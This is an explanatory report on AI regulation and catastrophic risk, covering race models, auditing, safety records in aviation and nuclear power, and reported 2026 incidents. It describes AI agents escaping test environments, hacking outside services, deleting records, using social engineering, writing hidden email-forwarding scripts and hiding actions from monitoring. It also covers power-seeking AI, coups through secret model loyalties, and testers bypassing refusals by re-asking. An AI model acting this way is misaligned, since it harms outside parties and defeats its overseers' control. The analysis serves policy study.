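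The best reply is that a regulator doesn't need to know everything. Some precautions against misuse are well understood. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for attacks, ban users and withdraw the model, and a law could require it to keep those abilities. The right requirements for preventing loss of control are much less clear, but a regulator can at least demand information and the means to halt a training run, which would be useful under many theories of what might go wrong.

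Regulators also need enough staff to check whether companies meet their requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. For example, if companies released ten models in a year and CAISI could test only four, the other six would be released without a completed test.

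The effect of a good rule can also depend on the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells an AI model to firms that adapt it. In this model, a moderate safety requirement on the provider always helps if those firms also spend something on safety. If they spend nothing, the requirement may backfire when the market is very competitive and the provider has a lot of bargaining power. Very strict rules on those firms may lead them not to use the AI model.

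### Compliance in place of safety

A required precaution can displace a better one. Suppose a developer has 50 people who understand how its models might fail, and a new law keeps 20 of them busy writing reports. The company can afford to hire more staff, but there may not be 20 more people with that knowledge. If the reports prevent less harm than the research those 20 would otherwise have done, the law has made the company less safe. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a collection of short stories by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, treats such outcomes as likely under heavy regulation.

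The post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* also predicts that companies will present a new and more dangerous model as a slight improvement on an old one to avoid recertification. It compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing certified as a version of an existing aircraft. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

A law can make it harder to avoid testing by basing the duty to test on the compute used or the results of a short standard test, rather than on whether the company calls the model new. It is harder to stop required work from displacing better precautions. Regulators can keep reports short and let companies substitute a better precaution for a required one, but then regulators must be able to judge whether it is better.

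Developers might also respond to one precaution by taking more risk elsewhere. In Gan's model, if every lab has to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs take compute away from customers and raise the share they use to make models more capable from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 percent.

### Careless, foreign and open-model developers

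The fifth premise is the most vulnerable, because a rule may bind only the companies that were already careful. If B in the two-company race thinks the danger is imaginary, it always chooses a safety level of 0.2. Without a rule, A's best choice is then 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 74 percent. A floor of 0.8 on A alone raises that chance to 75 percent. A's AI is much safer, but B now wins 92 percent of the time instead of 68. A milder floor of 0.6 would have lowered the risk by about a percentage point.

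In practice, company B might be abroad, or it might publish its models for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. Often both are true, since many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the best open models AISI tested in 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests, but AISI got around this just by asking again.

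Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap between open and closed models at 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and at about 4 months in general capabilities as of May. The open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

The true gap may be larger. The post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

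Because open models lag closed ones by a few months, rules for closed models mostly delay the risks. The delay is still useful if hospitals and software companies use it to fix their systems. A developer with a six-month lead over open models could also spend three months testing a model before release and still be about three months ahead. But if the tests took a year, open models would catch up before the release.

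Open models can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls this overstated, because a criminal group, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far, so the companies whose models are easiest to misuse would not be reviewed.

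The Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation warn that it would let foreign competitors catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from lowering their standards, but says this is much harder when the competitors are in different countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that China regulates AI too. It has required security assessments and content reviews for generative AI since July 2023, and some Chinese analysts fear that the rules slow their own companies more than Western ones. This reply is stronger against the claim that rules make a country lose the race than against the fear of a careless foreign developer, because reviewing what a chatbot says about politics doesn't make it less likely to escape control.

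*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using chip imports to pressure other countries to regulate frontier AI. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips. This would work best against countries that can't make or smuggle in enough chips. It would do nothing about open models that people have already downloaded.

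### Entrenchment and concentrated power

Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm helped to found Leading the Future, argued in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023) that some AI executives call for regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open models. He has an interest in the matter because he invests in AI start-ups, but compliance costs are a familiar way for regulation to favor large companies. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, the audits would take 0.05 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue at its current pace and 20 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million.

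Some people who worry about AI catastrophe share this concern. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* accuses the leading companies of using self-regulation as cover for regulatory capture. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented on the post *AI regulation is unsafe* that people who want AI rules to prevent extinction hadn't thought much about how regulatory capture could make extinction more likely. Another commenter had defended them by arguing that regulation often goes wrong but a world without it is even more doomed. Ngo distrusts such arguments because people who expect disaster can use them to justify almost any risky measure.

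Legislators can spare small companies by regulating only the most capable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules for frontier systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop, which would cover five to ten firms in the United States. But a threshold helps less when a company is about to become a frontier developer, and such a company would be the most likely to challenge the leaders.

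Entrenchment could even reduce the risk of accidents. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Wioletta Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. But these models leave out the risk of a seizure of power. Legislators would have to weigh that risk against the lower risk of accidents, as they would with a single national project.

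### What delay costs

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) says slowing AI down will cause deaths and compares it to murder. Slowing AI down may cause deaths, but, as in the medical model example, a delay can still prevent more deaths than it causes. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writing for himself in 2023, thought the US generally over-regulates and most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. He still favoured ambitious rules for AI, because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

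Delay can also increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Waiting lowers the total risk only if safety researchers learn enough in the meantime. If they learned nothing, waiting would only add exposure, and neither racing labs nor a regulator would have a reason to slow down.

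So a law that slows developers is most useful if it also protects the safety research that the delay is meant to allow. Timing also matters, because three-quarters of the hazard in Gan's full-speed scenario falls in the last three of the 18 months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accordingly defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability, which would not restrict weaker systems.

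### From lower risk to low enough risk

In the two-company race, the common floor cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 20 percent. That is a great improvement, but the remaining risk is still far too high, since few people would board an aircraft with a one in five chance of crashing.

Gan applies this distinction to the White House accord. Its audits might lower the risk by getting companies to spend more on safety, but they don't limit speed, so each company would gain as much as before by going faster. A common rule that delayed all three labs by at most 12 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. The labs would have to take more than four extra years to reduce it to 6 percent. A government that held its own companies back for that long would also have to keep foreign developers from overtaking them, which no domestic safety law can do alone.

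## The evidence on whether regulation prevents disasters

A race model can show how rules might make a catastrophe less likely, but we would need accident records to tell whether rules have ever done so. Catastrophes are too rare to provide useful records.

Suppose the world has a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a new law may have cut it to 0.5 percent. The table shows the chance of a period without a catastrophe at each level of risk.

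| Years | Chance of no catastrophe if the risk is still 1% | Chance of no catastrophe if it is now 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 299 | 5% | 22% |

It would take centuries to show that a law had cut the annual risk of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Someone who at first gave the law a 50 percent chance of having worked should raise that to only 51 percent after ten years without a catastrophe, and to 62 percent after a hundred. Statisticians usually want a result that would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring if the law had made no difference, which here would take 299 years without a catastrophe. Even if the law had halved the risk, there would be only a 22 percent chance of going that long without one. A study would have to count catastrophes for nearly 2,000 years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

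Because catastrophes are rare, researchers study ordinary accidents, near misses and breaches of rules, which happen often enough to measure. These are a good guide to catastrophes only if the two have similar causes.

### Workplace inspections

Inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened. An unusually bad year is partly bad luck, so injuries at those workplaces would often fall the next year even without an inspection. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore makes inspections look more effective than they are.

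California's safety agency avoided this problem by inspecting some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no effect on the businesses' sales, jobs or survival.

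The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they compared the inspected businesses with others of the same type and region. The US Department of Labor rates the study's evidence as moderate for this reason, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found much the same effect in a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent drop, which implies that a typical workplace in the programme would have had about 27 without an inspection. These workplaces had two to four times the average US injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

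Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using past data to choose which workplaces to inspect. A regulator of AI developers couldn't target its inspections that way, because there is no comparable record of harm.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If so, many employers had overlooked precautions that would have paid for themselves. A regulator can therefore help even when a company already has good financial reasons to be careful.

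### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The state limits how many factories an audit team can take on, makes factories change auditors after three years, and can decertify dishonest auditors. Even so, auditors and factory owners said an audit report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

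Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- Each factory had to use an auditor chosen at random.
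- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the factory.
- Independent engineers measured a random 20 percent of the readings again, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

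The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. Because the four changes came together, it isn't clear how much each contributed. The regulator was also able and willing to close factories, so better audits may achieve less where nobody acts on them.

An AI auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient. The pressure may be greater, because there are few frontier developers. An auditor with 50 equally valuable clients loses 2 percent of its income if one leaves, but an auditor with five loses 20 percent.

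*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before auditors can work for companies they have audited, and limits on the other services they can sell those companies. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the AI companies. These measures would help, but safeguards in Gujarat did little while factories could choose and pay their own auditors. A stronger system would charge developers a fee, let a public body assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

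Paying auditors independently wouldn't solve the problem of access, however. A second team can measure a chimney's smoke again two weeks later, but it can retest an AI model only if the developer still has that version and allows the test. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit safety group, to investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. They could look at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, well before that period. Auditors also need a legal right to see such evidence.

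### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Flying has become much safer under strict regulation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and pilot training explain part of this, and there is no unregulated airline industry for comparison.

Regulators clearly gave the aviation industry a way to learn from mistakes. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can order every airline to fix the same fault. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses in the US. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, so they have less reason to hide them.

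The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to certify much of the work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, overseen by only a few dozen FAA officials. The 737 MAX included software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor was faulty. Boeing made this software more powerful late in development, but the officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know that. In January 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving those officials.

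Delegated certification was also in use during decades of falling death rates, so it doesn't always lead to disaster. It is most dangerous when a company adds something new, is in a hurry to sell it, and knows much more about it than the regulator, as is the case with almost every new frontier AI model.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months after the second crash, and Congress tightened the rules for delegating certification work to manufacturers. They could make these corrections because the crashes, though terrible, left the rest of the world able to respond.

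### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed new requirements for training and equipment, and the companies that ran reactors set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects and grades every US nuclear plant. The grades aren't public, but INPO reads them out to the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses badly run companies in front of the others. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because each company knew that an accident at any plant could ruin all of them.

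Peer pressure alone didn't always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the government shut it in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed for a change of management. Its influence probably depended a good deal on the regulator's backing.

According to industry figures, unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of near misses, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The new rules, INPO and growing experience could all have contributed.

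No US reactor has melted down since 1979, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). If the risk were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no meltdowns would be only about 1 percent, so the risk is almost certainly lower. But the chance would be 64 percent at a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 80 percent at 1 in 20,000. Those chances are too close for the record to show whether regulation halved a risk that small.

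Japan also had nuclear regulators, but three reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011 after a tsunami higher than the plant's defences. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the regulators had been too close to the industry.

AI has some of the features that made INPO possible. There are only a few leading developers, and a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all of them. But AI lacks most of the other conditions that have helped make flying and nuclear power safer.

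| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known ways to fail | Thousands of past accidents to learn from | Well studied, but rare events can still surprise | Developers are still discovering them |
| Pace of change | Aircraft designs last for decades | Reactors run for decades | New models every few months |
| Accident data | Public investigations and confidential reports | Companies share reports through INPO | No common definition of an incident, and most disclosure is voluntary |
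| Rivalry | Airlines compete, but share safety information | In the 1980s, most US utilities had regional monopolies | Developers race, so information can help a rival |

The last row could be the hardest to change. A nuclear company could tell others how its pump had failed without losing customers to them. AI developers can also share some lessons without that risk, but Anthropic withheld findings from METR's report partly because the findings could show competitors how to develop AI faster.

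### How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

Hugging Face, not OpenAI or a regulator, discovered the July break-in. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all these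 conditions. Of the three states' laws, only California's SB 53 was in force. According to Mission Local, a California official told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

*Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also accessed four other public services. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models reached outside systems during tests that the company had mistakenly connected to the internet. In one of them, a model downloaded a real business's user data and deleted records. Meta has also reported unauthorised intrusions by its AI. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover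 these cases either.

In August, government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute also reported 19 actions in which models used social engineering, which means manipulating people to achieve a goal. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes them as unauthorised actions during security evaluations. No law required the companies to let the institute test their models.

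Nobody knows how many incidents there have been. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, California used its investigative powers to uncover about 50 cases that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

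OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, more than in any earlier period it had tracked. Some of that rise may have come from people paying more attention after the Hugging Face break-in. These figures measure different things, and without a common definition and a duty to report, they can't show whether the companies are becoming safer.

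### The pauses and the shelved release

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. The company itself announced the pause.

The next known escape came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In September, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The public learned of this from a Wall Street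 Journal report, which Reuters relayed.

OpenAI does not appear to have been under a legal order to take any of these steps, so they are evidence that AI companies sometimes slow down without being forced to by law. But OpenAI paused training only after its agents had got out, and it decided for itself when to resume. It also had reason to worry about the law, because California's attorney general had announced an investigation before the September pause. The pauses therefore don't show what a company would do if there were no regulators.

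OpenAI did make substantial changes. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing, and a large exercise in which OpenAI's agents tried to escape. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI says it has closed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

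On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another problem. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Finding such behaviour before it does harm is better than learning of it from a victim, but one case doesn't show a trend.

OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would have applied to the July tests, but it would not by itself have obliged developers to report what they found. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

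California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on existing general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. The state wants a court order requiring the company to stop the alleged conduct, as well as penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both entities, the penalties would total up to $400,000, about what OpenAI takes in every five minutes. A court could count many more violations, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

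Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can test what the bill would have prevented. SB 53 was largely meant to produce information, so it failed seriously by producing none about the break-in. That failure is much weaker evidence against inspections or licences, which no state had imposed on AI developers.

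### From ordinary accidents to catastrophe

There is good evidence that inspections reduce ordinary accidents and that independent auditors can reduce pollution, but the effects are moderate. Workplace inspections reduce serious injuries by 9 percent. If AI rules reduced the risk of catastrophe by the same proportion, a 10 percent chance would fall only to 9.1 percent.

The effect could also be much smaller, because a company can prevent minor accidents without preventing major ones. Hard hats and handrails, for example, prevent many injuries but don't prevent explosions. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005, and an independent panel found that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, while managers were visiting partly to congratulate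 the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work.

The AI incidents of 2026 resemble a possible AI catastrophe more than a fall from a ladder resembles an oil explosion. In these incidents, systems exceeded their limits, and people were slow to notice or stop them. Better containment, monitoring and emergency shutdowns would help with small incidents and some large ones. They would help less against a system that could behave well until it was able to defeat them.

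The evidence also applies more to some types of catastrophe than others. Inspectors can check whether a developer protects its models from theft or blocks users who ask for help with weapons, much as they check for other known hazards. The studies are much less relevant to a seizure of power, because the people who control the inspectors may be taking part in it.

Most safety improvements in aviation and nuclear power followed accidents that people survived and could study. If the first AI catastrophe left nobody able to correct the mistake, regulators would have to learn from near misses beforehand, and developers still don't have to report many of those.

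## The objection that law cannot bind a coalition stronger than the state

The regulator in Gujarat could close a polluting factory, and aviation regulators could ground the 737 MAX, because nobody at those companies was able to resist. The same is true of AI developers today. But it may not stay true of AI systems or of the people who control them, and this is the basis of a serious objection to relying on law for protection. The objection has two premises:

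1. Law restrains those who would rather break it only because the police, the courts and the army can defeat them.
2. A coalition that could cause a catastrophe against the interests of most humans could also defeat these enforcers, or replace them.

If both are true, law fails to restrain such a coalition when restraint matters most. In Becker's formula for deterrence, a $1 trillion fine that nobody can collect counts as zero, so any gain makes breaking the law worthwhile.

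Punishment can't deter a coalition that has already become strong enough to escape it. But law might still stop the coalition from growing that strong, and the coalition might not use its strength against people. Law can also still deal with weaker groups, including some that could cause a catastrophe. A cult of 50 people might kill millions by releasing a pandemic virus, but a few dozen police officers could arrest its members. The objection therefore mainly concerns loss of control over AI and seizures of power.

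The premise about force is also too simple. The police and the army enforce the law, but no stronger body forces them to. In almost any country the army could defeat the civilian government that gives it orders, yet in the most stable democracies it hasn't tried to for generations. Something other than superior force must be restraining it. The objection therefore depends on whether that restraint would survive once AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials.

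### Why rulers have needed cooperation

David Hume's *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) asks why large populations submit so easily to a few rulers. Hume argued that rulers can't control them by strength, because "Force is always on the side of the governed". Rulers depend on opinion, by which he meant people's beliefs that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. Fear is secondary, because a tyrant can frighten very few people by his own strength and becomes frightening only when others already obey him. Hume wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals but still had to win over his guards.

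Suppose a ruler has 1,000 guards and needs 500 of them to hold a city. If 400 refuse an order to fire on a crowd, the ruler still has enough, but if 600 refuse, the ruler loses the city. The ruler can punish a guard who refuses alone, so before refusing, each guard has to believe that hundreds of others will refuse too.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) treats policing rulers as a coordination problem of this kind. Democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, and they will if citizens would react together to a breach. Citizens find it hard to coordinate this reaction by themselves because their situations differ. If a ruler takes land from one group and gives it to another, the second group may be slow to object.

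Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, use a model with one seller and two buyers to show how law can help even without police. Say each buyer's trade is worth $100 a year to the seller, who can gain $150 by cheating one of them. If only the cheated buyer boycotts the seller for a year, the seller loses $100 and comes out $50 ahead. If both boycott, the seller loses $200 and ends up $50 worse off. The buyers therefore need to act together, but each has a private view of what counts as cheating. A public standard solves this problem if each buyer knows that the other is using it too, because both then know when to boycott.

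Buyers also lose something in a boycott, so a buyer will join one on somebody else's behalf only if the standard also forbids enough of the things that would hurt her. The law therefore has to protect every buyer whose help the punishment requires. Hadfield and Weingast add in a footnote that it doesn't have to protect anyone else.

Magna Carta, which English barons forced on King John in 1215, fits that footnote well. It gave many of its protections to free men, at a time when much of the peasantry was unfree. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* argues that one condition for a constitution to be self-enforcing is that it reflects an exchange from which both the ruler and the citizens gain. King John needed the barons' money and soldiers, but a ruler who needed nothing from the citizens would have no reason to make such an exchange.

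### What AI workers and soldiers would change

Suppose the ruler of the city buys machines that do the work of 500 guards and obey every order. The ruler can then hold the city even if all 1,000 human guards refuse. The boycott fails in the same way if the seller finds other customers and each buyer's trade is then worth only $30 to it. Together the two buyers can cost it only $60, which won't stop it from taking $150.

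The ruler now faces little consequence for breaking the law, even if the law is as clear as before and everybody agrees that the ruler has broken it. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a legal order could then survive without protecting ordinary people, because enforcement wouldn't depend on them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how much governments now depend on people. Most taxpayers pay without the state having to force them. Officials and judges use discretion when applying rules. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services.

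AI could make a coup easier without replacing everyone involved. Suppose a plot needs 10,000 people, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 22,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 100, that chance rises to 90 percent. Real people influence each other, so the first figure is too low, but a plot that needs fewer people is still much easier to keep secret.

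AI could also help restrain such a coalition. Journalists could use it to search public records for abuses, and developers could train military systems to refuse unlawful orders. Whether AI helps the coalition more than it restrains it depends a good deal on who controls the training and who can check it.

### Three possible coalitions

AI systems acting together, company leaders who use AI systems, and officials who use them would each start from a different position.

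| Coalition | What restrains it now | What could remove the restraint | What law could require beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems acting together | People can switch them off or retrain them | Dependence on systems that nobody can check or replace | Monitoring and shutdown procedures that work |
| Company leaders | Police and courts | Sole use of the strongest AI, or hidden loyalties in the state's own systems | Independent tests of models that the government uses |
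| Officials | Refusal by soldiers, staff, judges and voters | AI that does the staff's work and obeys one person | Military AI that doesn't answer to one person alone |

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explains how AI systems could become a coalition without anyone planning it. Developers search for systems that perform well in training. A system that seeks influence will perform well, because doing so is a good way to get influence. Tests for good behaviour may not remove it, since it has a reason to pass them. Such systems would make themselves useful until companies, police forces and armies relied on them so heavily that people couldn't recover if many failed at once. At that point, the systems would no longer gain by behaving well. A war or cyberattack might set off a chain of failures, or machines might ignore a general's orders.

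Joe Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2022) argues that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that plans ahead and has the wrong goals would therefore often have a reason to gain power and to keep people from taking it away.

Whether these systems could defeat the state depends on whether they would act together. Richard Ngo, commenting on Christiano's post, objected that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore police each other. He pointed out that world leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, answered that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement among themselves. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's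 companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were far less powerful than either.

The objection's second premise is false of AI companies today. Their leaders have no army, so the police can arrest them and a court can seize their data centres. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes two ways that could change. A few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves, or they might give models a secret loyalty to them that remains when governments and armies use those models. Either would take time and leave something to inspect. A government can refuse to install a model in military equipment until independent experts have tested it, although hidden loyalties may be hard to find.

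Officials who command the army already give the enforcers their orders, so they don't need to defeat them. Davidson and colleagues' other main concern is that a head of state could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to one person. A law that relies on the president's agencies to restrain the president would then be nearly useless. The objection is therefore strongest in the case of officials. But unlike the other coalitions, officials depend on the law for their authority, so if they cancel an election or defy a court ruling, everyone they still need may stop obeying them.

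AI systems that always obey their owners won't form a coalition of their own, but they would carry out a coup if their owners ordered one. People who seized power this way would also have to trust the AI, because they would have few humans left to check what it was doing, so a human coup could end with AI systems in control.

### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. People now influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and markets can't work without their labour. If AI took over that labour, elections and courts could continue, but the state would have less reason to serve people, as Drago and Laine also argue.

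This might happen with a tax on AI companies. Suppose AI does most of the work in a country, and the government collects $1 trillion a year from the companies that run it. The government spends 80 percent of this on schools, hospitals, pensions and payments to citizens. Then a rival country puts more AI into its army, so the government moves some of the money to its own army. Its AI advisers calculate that a new data centre will add more to next year's revenue than a new school will. Parliament approves each change in spending, and the companies pay the tax in full throughout.

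| | Tax collected | Share spent on people | Amount spent on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $1 trillion | 80% | $800 billion |
| Later | $10 trillion | 20% | $2 trillion |
| Later still | $20 trillion | 2% | $400 billion |

In the middle row, people receive two and a half times as much money as before, but a much smaller share of the economy's output. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could look like a great success, with rising incomes and little crime. But AI companies also need land and energy, and if their demand had tripled the prices of both, the $2 trillion would buy less of either than the original $800 billion did. The last row is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy.

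Nobody breaks the law in this example, and the tax does what the statute requires, so stronger enforcement wouldn't help. The failure is that parliament sets the budget every year, and each year it has less reason to spend the money on people.

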